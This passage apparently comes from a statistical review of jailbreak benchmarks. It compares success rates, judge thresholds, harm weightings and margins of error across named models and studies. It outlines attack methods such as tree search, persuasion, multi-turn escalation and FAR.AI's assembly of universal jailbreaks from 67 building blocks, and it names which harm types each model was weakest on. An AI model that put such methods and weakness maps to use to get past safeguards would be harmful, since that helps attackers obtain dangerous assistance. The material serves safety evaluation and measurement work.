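AI4I ran only tree search and persuasion attacks against Fable 5.1. AI4I abandoned iterative rewriting because of the cost and did not run static obfuscation. Pooling all the attacks run on each model would give success rates of 8.2% for Fable 5.1 and 2.0% for Opus 4.8, but the difference comes largely from the lack of static attacks in Fable 5.1's results.

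Raw totals of harmful answers are no better for comparing models, because they depend on how many runs each model faced. AI4I's announcement, *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026), reported these totals as well as the highest success rates. By the revised count, Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 harmful answers and Fable 5.1 gave 1,282, but Fable 5.1 faced less than a quarter as many runs.

The revised version therefore compares the three models on a matched subset, the two attacks used on all of them. Each attack has 7,826 runs per model, so the pooled rate equals the equal-weight mean.

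| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of runs that got an answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered runs only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered runs only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 have almost the same worst-case rate. Their tree-search results differ by 18 successes out of 7,826, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the gap between 5.76% and 8.19% comes from persuasion. A developer who tracked only the worst-case rate would have missed this weakness in Fable 5.1.

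The comparison is also seriously flawed, as AI4I acknowledges, because it didn't use the same attacker model throughout. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrote the prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote those for Fable 5.1. In the tree search against Fable 5.1, the attacker model also did its own scoring. Fable 5.1's higher rate might therefore partly reflect a better attacker.

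AI4I gives three reasons to doubt that this explains the whole difference. First, the two attacker models are similar in size and origin. Second, a stronger attacker should not make a target look safer, yet tree search succeeded on 10.2% of child safety requests against Fable 5 and only 5.5% against Fable 5.1. Third, AI4I expects a stronger attacker to help all attacks about equally, but it reports a large gap for persuasion and none for tree search among answered runs. However, its own table shows a tree search gap among those runs, 9.74% against 12.07%.

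The expectation is doubtful anyway. Persuasion depends on a single well-written message, so a better writer may help it more than it helps a search that can discard its bad attempts. AI4I considers the direction of the difference sound but its size uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would help settle the matter, but the institute has not done this.

### Runs that got no answer

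Fable 5 returned an empty response in 44% of the matched runs. When AI4I excluded the empty responses, tree search succeeded about equally often against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. AI4I concluded that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came mostly from declining to engage, and that only its resistance to persuasion showed a real difference in robustness.

This reading depends on what the empty responses were. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that the Fable models have external filters. If a filter blocks a request before the model has written anything, the developer's software receives a response with no content. Opus 4.8 is not on the list of models with these filters. Many of the empty responses may therefore be cases where Fable 5's safeguards worked, and excluding them would remove those successes from its score.

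Filters might also explain why the Fable models did so well on cybersecurity, with matched success rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, compared with 9.2% for Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters are intentionally broad and cover offensive cybersecurity. In Anthropic's apps, blocked cybersecurity requests normally go to Opus 4.8 instead, but software that connects directly to the model has to turn this switching on. If AI4I had turned it on, Opus 4.8 would have answered many of the cybersecurity requests meant for Fable 5, and the success rates would probably have been higher.

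But only about 9% of the requests concern cybersecurity, so that category cannot explain most of Fable 5's empty responses. Anthropic also lists a general filter category for other breaches of its usage policy. Some of the empty responses may instead have been technical failures, especially since AI4I reached the models through an intermediary service. Anthropic's responses include a code for refusals and usually name the policy area, so testers can tell refusals from technical failures by saving those fields.

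Even if every empty response came from a filter, the success rate among answered runs would not show how Fable 5 would behave without one. The blocked prompts may have been more dangerous than the ones that got through, and nobody knows how the model would have answered them. Tree search got no answer in about 48% of its runs against Fable 5, so its success rate without a filter could have been anywhere from 5% to about 53%.

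Someone who wants to know how often an attacker gets harmful help from the service should count blocked runs as failed attacks. Excluding them measures only how often the answers that arrive are harmful.

### How many judges must agree

AI4I kept each judge's verdicts, so it could recalculate the matched rates for every possible threshold:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
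|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest jailbreak rate at every threshold. Opus 4.8 has the highest if one or two judges are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest under the stricter rules, so whether Fable 5.1 is easier to jailbreak than Opus 4.8 depends on the threshold.

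Requiring all five judges to agree, instead of four, divides the rate by 4.2 for Opus 4.8, 3.3 for Fable 5 and 2.0 for Fable 5.1. AI4I describes these factors as similar, but the largest is more than twice the smallest. The judges disagree much more often about Opus 4.8's answers, which may be less clearly harmful or may involve kinds of harm that the judges find harder to assess. In the revised version, AI4I takes the widening gap between the two Fable models as a sign that Fable 5.1's answers are truly harmful, but agreement between judges cannot establish this without human labels. AI4I's human reviewers checked only small samples of the successes.

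The judges also vary in strictness. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the flagged responses, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. If all five must agree, a response that the strictest judge rejects doesn't count as a success, even when the other four confirm it. None of the thresholds can recover successes that the scoring model failed to flag, because the panel reviewed only flagged responses.

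### What changed after the first version

In the first version, a response counted as a success only if two of three judges accepted it. One judge accepted 99–100% of the flagged responses, so usually only one of the other two had to accept a response for it to count.

The new panel reduced total successes from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5, over the same number of runs. Opus 4.8's pooled rate fell from 2.4% to 2.0%, its equal-weight mean from 5.8% to 4.8%, and its worst-case rate from 11.5% to 8.5%. The first version had stressed that tree search succeeded against Opus 4.8 at a rate of 10% or more, but no attack reaches 10% against that model under the new panel.

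The new panel confirmed more successes in some cases and fewer in others. For iterative rewriting against Fable 5, confirmed successes rose from 162 to 177. For tree search against Opus 4.8, child safety successes fell from 206 to 139, while cybersecurity successes stayed at 83. For iterative rewriting, cybersecurity successes rose from 120 to 134. Replacing the judges therefore changed both the overall rate and which types of harm looked most serious.

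Some of the apparent changes arise because the two versions count different attacks. The first version gave Opus 4.8 a success rate of 11.5% for phishing and ransomware, its worst subtype. The revised version gives 26.7%, although its panel was usually stricter. The first figure pools all four families of attack, including the six disguises that almost never worked, while the second covers only tree search and persuasion. A reader comparing the two figures might think the model had become far more dangerous.

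The revised text still contains some figures from the old panel. It gives Opus 4.8's resistance to its worst attack as 89%, which should now be about 91%. It also says that 247 of Fable 5's 477 tree-search successes came at the first step, but its table lists 393 successes. The table is the better source of counts for readers who want to reuse the results.

### Different weaknesses in each model

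The overall rates conceal large differences between types of harm. These are the matched rates, calculated from the revised counts:

| Type of harm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Ethical and social | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Content and cultural | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
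| Safety and physical | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Decisions and advice | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Information and political | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |

The models' weaknesses overlap even less among the 55 subtypes. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and exploit development (21.9%), where the Fable models had rates at or near zero. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three for misinformation (21.7%), though its overall rate was the lowest.

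These extremes may well be partly due to chance, because they are picked from 165 rates (55 subtypes for three models) and each subtype contains between 28 and 599 requests. But the main pattern is too large to be due to chance. Across all cybersecurity requests, the two attacks succeeded 134 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5.1, out of about 1,450 runs each.

Developers also protect some areas more than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, FAR.AI describes companies making models more robust to a subset of misuse requests. A new model can then look very robust in its developer's own safety report, while users quickly find other requests that produce toxic answers. An average that gives most weight to the protected subset will obscure the difference.

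### Choosing weights for types of harm

A single rate for all types of harm gives each type a weight, even if the tester never chose one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that weighting requests equally is different from weighting categories equally, and ask researchers to state which they did. AI4I weights requests equally. Its category for decisions and advice (including medical, legal and financial advice) has about 1,590 requests, while cybersecurity has about 725 and child safety about 750, so advice counts more than the other two combined. According to AI4I, the category sizes reflect the distribution of documented harms, but that distribution doesn't show how much damage each harm does or how often attackers attempt it.

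*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium, instead gives every hazard the same weight by using 24 requests for each of 11 hazards. This keeps large categories from dominating, but it makes defamation count as much as weapons capable of mass harm. Splitting one hazard into two would double its influence. Equal weights are easy to explain and hard to manipulate after seeing the results, but choosing them is still a judgement about what matters.

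The AI4I results can be recalculated under different weights:

| Weighting | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request equal | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Every type of harm equal | 5.6% | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Cybersecurity and child safety count three times as much as other types | 6.8% | 2.5% | 6.1% |

Opus 4.8 looks better than Fable 5.1 if cybersecurity and child safety are weighted less than about 2.2 times as heavily as the other types of harm, and worse if they are weighted more. Anyone who considers those harms at least three times as serious as the average request would reverse AI4I's order for these two models.

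Fable 5's first place depends much less on the weights. AI4I says that it did best in nine of the ten categories, but the counts support only eight. Opus 4.8 had fewer successes for information and political harms (37 against 41), and Fable 5.1 had fewer for child safety (75 against 77). These differences are so small that Fable 5 has the lowest average unless nearly all the weight goes to one of those two categories. A tester without agreed weights can still report this kind of result by publishing the separate rates and checking which conclusions hold across a wide range of weights.

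Weights based on severity or frequency need a justification from outside the jailbreak test. If the aim is to estimate total harm, the calculation for each type of harm *h* is

expected harm = Σ *f*ₕ · *r*ₕ · *s*ₕ,

where *f*ₕ is the number of attacks, *r*ₕ is their success rate and *s*ₕ is the average damage from a success. The proper weight for a success rate is therefore frequency multiplied by severity. Using only one of the two can be badly misleading. Suppose a service faces 10,000 phishing attacks a month, of which 10% succeed and each success does one unit of damage. It also faces ten attacks seeking help with a weapon, of which 1% succeed, at 100,000 units each. The expected damage is 1,000 units from phishing and 10,000 from the weapon, even though phishing is far more common and succeeds ten times as often.

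A company can estimate frequency roughly from its logs. Estimating severity requires evidence about how much a jailbroken answer adds to what the attacker could already do, and a decision about how to compare different kinds of damage. If experts' estimates of severity differ a hundredfold, a weighted average that uses only one of them will look more precise than it is. A separate limit for the most serious harms is usually better, because it prevents a good score on copyright requests from offsetting a bad one on weapons.

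AI4I warns that, with millions of interactions a day, success rates like the ones it measured would produce a steady stream of harmful answers. The number of harmful answers also depends on how often people make such attacks, because the rates apply to deliberate attacks with AI4I's methods and most interactions with a chatbot are not attacks. If one million conversations a day included 100 tree searches like AI4I's, the revised rate of 8.5% for Opus 4.8 would imply about nine successes a day, compared with 85,000 if the same rate were applied to every conversation.

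## Averaging and ranking across models

A company choosing a model needs results only for the models on its shortlist. A regulator or journalist who wants to describe AI models in general has to combine rates from many models and decide how much weight to give each one.

### Which models a mean describes

Suppose four models have success rates of 2%, 2%, 60% and 60% on the same test. Their mean and median are both 31%, which is far from the rate of any of them. If the tester adds two more models with rates of 60%, the mean rises to about 41%, although none of the original models has changed. Someone who compared only the two means might think that safeguards had got worse.

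The right weights depend on which models the mean is supposed to describe. If it describes only the models tested, each counts once and 31% is correct. That mean can be useful for comparing two attacks on the same set of models, but it shows little about models outside that set, because the tester chose which ones to include.

If the population is the models people use, each model should count in proportion to its use. Suppose the two safer models handle 90% of all conversations. The weighted mean is then

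0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%.

Weighting each model's success rate by its share of conversations would give the chance of success for an attack on a conversation picked at random. This average describes real attacks only if attackers choose models as ordinary users do. An attacker who can reach every model in the average has reason to pick one with a 60% success rate, even if few other people use it. A model can also remain available to attackers after most users have moved on, because people who downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it.

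### Cisco's 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if buyers conclude that models need extra protection. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, and the models together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The results do not cover finished products with their own system prompts and filters.

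Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. These nine models include both extremes of each range:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
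| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |

Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn rate of the 15 models but the lowest multi-turn rate. Conley and Chang conclude that a low single-turn rate does not reliably indicate resistance to longer attacks, and the table supports this conclusion.

The size of each model's change is harder to interpret. An attacker with several turns could always start with a single-turn prompt, so extra turns alone should not cut Nova Lite's rate by more than half. The two tests label their content differently, which suggests that they use different requests as well as different methods. GPT-5.4's ninefold increase therefore cannot be attributed to extra turns alone. Cisco's team also chose prompts partly because they were known to work well, so the rates do not estimate how often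 attacks succeed in ordinary use.

The mean of the 15 multi-turn rates is 27.5%, but ten of the models are below it and the median is 16.2%. The mean also depends on how many entries each developer has on the list. Anthropic has five models, all between 11% and 17%, while Google has only Gemini 3 Pro. Averaging within each developer first, and then across the five developers, gives 38.7%. Grok 4.1 Fast appears twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Leaving out the version without reasoning lowers the mean from 27.5% to 23.2%.

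The margin of error for the mean also depends on which population the mean is meant to describe. The 15 models faced an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks each. If those attacks were independent, the mean for these particular models would be accurate to within about one percentage point. Treating the 15 as a random sample of closed models would widen the margin to about 13 points, because the models differ so much. Even that margin is too small, since the sample wasn't random and models from the same developer are often alike.

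Averages over models can also hide how models respond to a particular attack. When Conley and Chang pooled results from 15 models for each of five conversational strategies, the success rates ranged only from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. But under every strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. A buyer would learn far more from one model's results than from knowing which strategy worked best across all 15.

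### Separate scores and letter-style grades

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes a separate report on each model. In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 such reports and 17 benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks test safeguards against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, using both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks on 54 models. The requests are private. The score is the chance of a break within one attempt, so it is a one-shot rate:

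| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

With 50 attempts per request, a one-shot rate of 1.4% could become anything from 1.4% to about 51%.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymised models for prizes. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the break rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are not comparable with the benchmark scores, because participants choose their own attacks and differ greatly in skill. In one set of competition totals, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants achieved any break. Those totals include 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, a pooled rate of 2.8%. Each attempt is a single user message, so someone who needs ten messages to get one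 break has a rate of 10%, even if every conversation ends in success.

MLCommons, the industry consortium that gives every hazard equal weight in its v1.0 design, takes another approach. Goel, Parrish and colleagues, in *AILuminate Security*, introduced v0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. The test first measures how each system handles MLCommons' baseline of 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories, without jailbreaks. It then measures the same system under attack. The difference is what MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the Resilience Gap. In terms of unsafe responses,

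Resilience Gap = rate under attack − rate without an attack.

The gap between a system's rates with and without jailbreaks separates the effect of the jailbreaks from the system's ordinary failures, but it would be a poor basis for a ranking. A system whose rate rises from 40% to 45% has a gap of 5 points, and one whose rate rises from 2% to 12% has a gap of 10 points. The second system is safer under both conditions, despite its larger gap.

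MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* also converts each rate into one of five grades. None of the 39 text systems tested got a grade above Good under attack. Thirty-five got a lower grade than in the baseline test, 29 by one level and six by two. The other four kept the same grade, although MLCommons reports that no system's jailbreak score matched its safety rating.

Grades are easy to read but hide the size of a change. Good covers 7.7% to 23.1%, so a system that goes from 8% to 23% keeps its grade, while one that goes from 23% to 24% drops to Fair. MLCommons also lists several limits, including English-only tests, single-turn attacks and an automated judge that is not yet accurate enough for high-stakes decisions. It withheld the systems' names, so buyers cannot use the results to choose a product, and outsiders cannot weight the results by how much each system is used.

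The next version, v0.7, came out in February 2026 and contains no new scores. MLCommons (2026) describes it as a method for classifying attacks by how they work. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) point out that well-known styles of jailbreak tend to dominate test collections. They recommend sampling evenly across mechanisms and reporting results for each one. This would make it harder for a developer to get a good average by blocking only the familiar styles, though weighting mechanisms equally is no more natural than weighting hazards equally.

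### Scores that reward harmless answers

Since success rates do not penalise over-refusal, some measures combine refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched one on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes its Safety Index, which has five components:

- FORTRESS-AA, a version of a public test of misuse relevant to national security and public safety
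- CyberSecEval-AA, based on a public cybersecurity test
- Iris Safety-AA, based on another public safety test
- OR-Bench-AA, based on a public test of over-refusal
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques

The original *FORTRESS* (2025) paper explains that models are tested on both harmful and harmless requests because safeguards should keep dangerous knowledge from attackers without making the model less useful to everyone else. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias and political preference, where developers may reasonably disagree about the correct answer.

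Artificial Analysis combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of answers to harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. An arithmetic version of such a score would be

score = *w* × refusal rate + (1 − *w*) × answer rate,

where *w* is more than one-half. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 91% and answers 97%. If *w* is two-thirds, A scores 92.7 and B scores 93.0. B comes out slightly ahead, although it complies with nine times as many harmful requests. If *w* is 0.8, A leads by 95.2 to 92.2. The order changes at a weight of 0.68.

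The score also depends on the type of mean. With *w* at two-thirds, a model that refuses everything would score 67 under this arithmetic formula. It would score zero under a harmonic mean, which drops sharply when either value is very low. No weight is technically correct, because a hospital and a public chatbot for teenagers may reasonably want different trade-offs. Publishing the two rates next to the composite lets each buyer apply its own weight.

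The index tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models locally without external filters. Artificial Analysis says this simulates how a motivated attacker could use each model. Like CAISI's similar set-up, this method suits comparisons of the risk from different releases. It would mislead a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind a good filter, because the company's users could not remove the filter.

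*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, argues that developers should report results both with and without their safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how much risk would remain if the safeguards failed, and tests with them show whether they work. The index reports results for closed models only with safeguards and for open-weight models only without filters.

Broader composite scores can almost hide a model's weakness to jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected scores from HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that averages five tests, with higher scores being better. One test uses HarmBench, and another, XSTest, checks for over-refusal.

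| Model | HarmBench | XSTest | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The models' HarmBench scores are up to 58 points apart, but their averages differ by only 14 points because nearly every model did well on the other four tests, which make up 80% of the average. Grok-4's average of 0.84 looks respectable unless the reader also sees its HarmBench score of 0.40. These models date from 2025, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

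### How much of a difference could be chance

For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent requests, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A rate of 30% on 50 requests has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests.

The formula works badly for rates near zero. One success in 50 gives 2% plus or minus about 4 points, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%. Even with no successes in 50 requests, the true rate could be around 6%. These errors matter more as models improve, because many of the rates people want to compare are now in the low single digits. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol differ by 0.9 points on Gray Swan's chemical test, and distinguishing them with separate samples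 would take about 1,700 independent attempts per model.

Repeated attempts on one request are not independent. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 requests and succeeds on 30% of the 500 responses. Using 500 as *n* gives a margin of 4 points. But if the model always answers some requests and always refuses the rest, the nine extra attempts add no information and the margin is still 13 points. Most tests fall somewhere in between. With *m* attempts per request, the variance is larger than for independent attempts by a factor of

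1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ measures how alike the results for one request are. It is 0 if every request has the same chance of success and 1 if each request either always succeeds or always fails. With ρ at 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 500 responses are worth about 91 independent ones and the margin is about 9 points. Testers do not have to estimate ρ separately. They can calculate a success rate for each request and base the margin on how much those 50 rates vary.

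Cisco calculates its margins of error as if every attack were independent, although its multi-turn test has about 4.8 attacks per conversation. For a model with a 13% success rate, 466 independent attacks would give a margin of about 3 points. If all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together, there would be only about 97 independent results per model, and the margin would be nearly 7 points. The same problem affects a test with 24 requests per hazard, as in the v1.0 design from MLCommons, because the result for each hazard is based on the same 24 requests however many jailbreaks the tester applies to them.

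Comparisons between models can be more precise than the separate margins suggest, provided both models face the same requests. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 60 of 200 requests against model A and on 44 against model B. Treating these as separate samples gives a difference of 8 points with a 95% interval from about −1 to 17, so the models might be equally vulnerable. But the tester can also count how often the two results disagree:

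| | Succeeds on B | Fails on B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on A | 36 | 24 |
| Fails on A | 8 | 132 |

The 168 requests with the same result on both models reveal nothing about which one is safer. The evidence comes from the other 32, where A failed to refuse three times as often as B. If *b* and *c* are the two counts of disagreements, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

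With *b* = 24 and *c* = 8, this is about 5.4 points, so the interval runs from about 3 to 13 points and A is clearly more vulnerable on this kind of request. Pairing helps because some requests are hard for almost every model to refuse, and comparing results request by request removes that shared variation. Readers can make this comparison only if the tester publishes the verdict for each request, not just the totals.

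Conley and Chang suggest that companies hold back a new release if the success rate rises by more than 3 points on any of the three most effective attack procedures or the three weakest content types. They chose 3 points because it exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's overall single-turn rate, which was 2.1 points on 2,006 prompts. But each procedure covers only some of those prompts. If a procedure had 100 prompts and a success rate of 30%, the rate would rise by more than 3 points between two independent tests of an unchanged model about a third of the time. Using the same prompts for both releases would reduce these false alarms, but a company would still need a higher threshold for small groups of prompts.

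### Ranks need intervals too

Some rankings use measures other than success rates. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks models by how much a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. Whatever the measure, a model's rank also depends on the results for all the other models, so it can be much less certain than the model's own score.

In Cisco's multi-turn test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the sixth-lowest jailbreak success rate, at 13.36%. If all the attacks were independent, comparing it with each other model at the 95% level would show only Nova 2 Lite as clearly better and seven models as clearly worse, so Sonnet 4.6 could rank anywhere from second to eighth. If only whole conversations were independent, it could rank anywhere from first to ninth. Correcting for the number of comparisons would widen both ranges.

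By the same calculation, first place is uncertain. Nova 2 Lite's rate of 7.89% is 3.3 points below Claude Opus 4.5's, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero even if every attack was independent. Gemini 3 Pro, at 73%, clearly did worse than all the Claude models. Reporting Cisco's results as a few groups would be more accurate than ranking the models from 1 to 15, and Conley and Chang do sort them into three bands.

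When testers have enough data, they can get rank intervals by resampling. They draw a new set of requests at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then recalculate every model's rate and rank. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of a model's ranks gives its interval. They should draw whole requests or conversations, with all their attempts, because drawing single attempts would treat them as independent and make the ranks look more precise than they are.

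The more models a ranking includes, the more chance tends to exaggerate the gap between the best and the worst. Suppose ten models all have a true success rate of 5% and each is tested on its own sample of 200 requests. Chance alone would typically put the best at about 3% and the worst at about 7.5%. A journalist might then report that one model was more than twice as vulnerable as another, although all ten were equally safe. Retesting only the top and bottom models on new requests would be a quick way to check whether the gap is real.

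### When a multilevel model helps

Plain averages are sometimes unsuitable because one AI model may have been tested on harder requests than another, or each combination of AI model and harm may have only a few attempts. A multilevel model is a statistical model that uses all the results together to estimate the separate effects of AI models, requests and attacks.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* analysis uses a simple relative of this approach, the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It covers 81 AI models and 450 prompts, a mixture of dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The chance that a model handles a prompt correctly is

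Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *z*)),

where θ is the model's ability and *z* is the prompt's difficulty. If θ = 2, the model gets 88% of prompts right when *z* = 0 but only 50% when *z* = 2. Two models can therefore have different raw scores because one got harder prompts, and the formula can correct for this as long as enough models share enough prompts.

The researchers fitted the formula to 80% of the 36,450 responses and tested it on the rest. Given one correct and one incorrect response from the rest, it assigned the correct one a higher chance of being correct about 90% of the time. But a single ability score implies that the models rank in the same order on every prompt, which is implausible for both XSTest and jailbreaks. On XSTest, a model that refuses everything would get every dangerous request right and every harmless one wrong. On jailbreaks, AI4I found Opus 4.8 weak on phishing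 and Fable 5.1 weak on psychological manipulation. A useful statistical model would need separate effects for each type of harm.

Multilevel models also help with very small groups, by pulling extreme results towards the average. Most of Cisco's combinations of model and content category have only five attacks, so the observed rate can only be a multiple of 20%. Suppose a model with an overall rate of 13% fails in two of the five attacks in one category. Its raw rate there is 40%. If the data show that categories usually differ only modestly, the statistical model might give the overall rate as much weight as 20 further attacks, which leads to an estimate of

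(2 + 0.13 × 20) / (5 + 20) ≈ 18%.

The size of the adjustment should depend on how much the categories vary. A real weakness in one category will look smaller than it is until more attacks confirm it, so testers should treat a result like this as a reason to test further. Conley and Chang give the same advice about their smallest groups.

If every AI model was tested with the same attacks on the same large set of requests, a multilevel model will produce almost the same ranking as the plain rates, which are easier to check. A multilevel model also cannot separate effects that always occur together, such as those of Fable 5.1 and the newer attacker model in AI4I's test.

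## Measuring an attacker's cost and a jailbreak's severity

A success rate does not measure how hard it is to find a reliable jailbreak, or how much damage that jailbreak would make possible. FAR.AI has tried to measure the difficulty by estimating what an attacker would have to spend. To assess the potential damage, AI companies have proposed rating the severity of each jailbreak, much as security teams already rate software flaws.

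### How FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks

For FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues counted universal jailbreaks instead of averaging success rates. Their main results, from July 2026, compare Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They include 23 framings that carry the harmful request, along with additions, disguises for the text and fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. A program assembled 1,000 static attacks from them at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 static attacks.

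The test has 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half openly state a harmful aim. The other half are technical questions with no stated motive, chosen because the answers have little legitimate use. Two outside experts reviewed each one, and they agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where some questions could have an innocent purpose. As a control, the team sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Fable 5 with none.

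Running every attack on every request against four models would take about 2.2 million tests, so the team eliminated weak attacks early. The team first tested each attack on eight requests per domain, and an attack needed four successes to continue in that domain. It then had to succeed on half of 24 new requests, and finally on 75% of all 72. The first screen eliminates few strong attacks. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass it about 97% of the time, compared with about 6% for one with a rate of 20%.

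| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimate) |

A jailbreak counts here if it was universal in at least one domain. Under random search, the difference between Grok and Gemini is too large to be chance, since the 95% intervals are about 50 to 80 jailbreaks for Grok and 11 to 28 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues say the expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks. Because the expert had half as many attacks, the share that worked rose even more, from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini.

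The expert's attacks worked best in the same domains as the random ones, with a correlation of 0.93 across the two models and five domains. Random search was therefore a good guide to where these two models were weak, but it greatly understated how vulnerable they were to an experienced attacker.

### Turning jailbreaks into dollars

The $58 and $278 averages are the total fees for using the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total fees of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, so the averages differ mainly because the search found different numbers of jailbreaks.

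*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the result for Grok 4.5 when it says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report found no universal biology jailbreak for that model, even with expert guidance.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost of finding the first. They assume that the attacker tries candidates in random order, screens each on eight requests, and tests any that pass on 103. A test of that size can usually distinguish a jailbreak with a true success rate of 85% from one at 75%. The expected cost is

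cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *R*,

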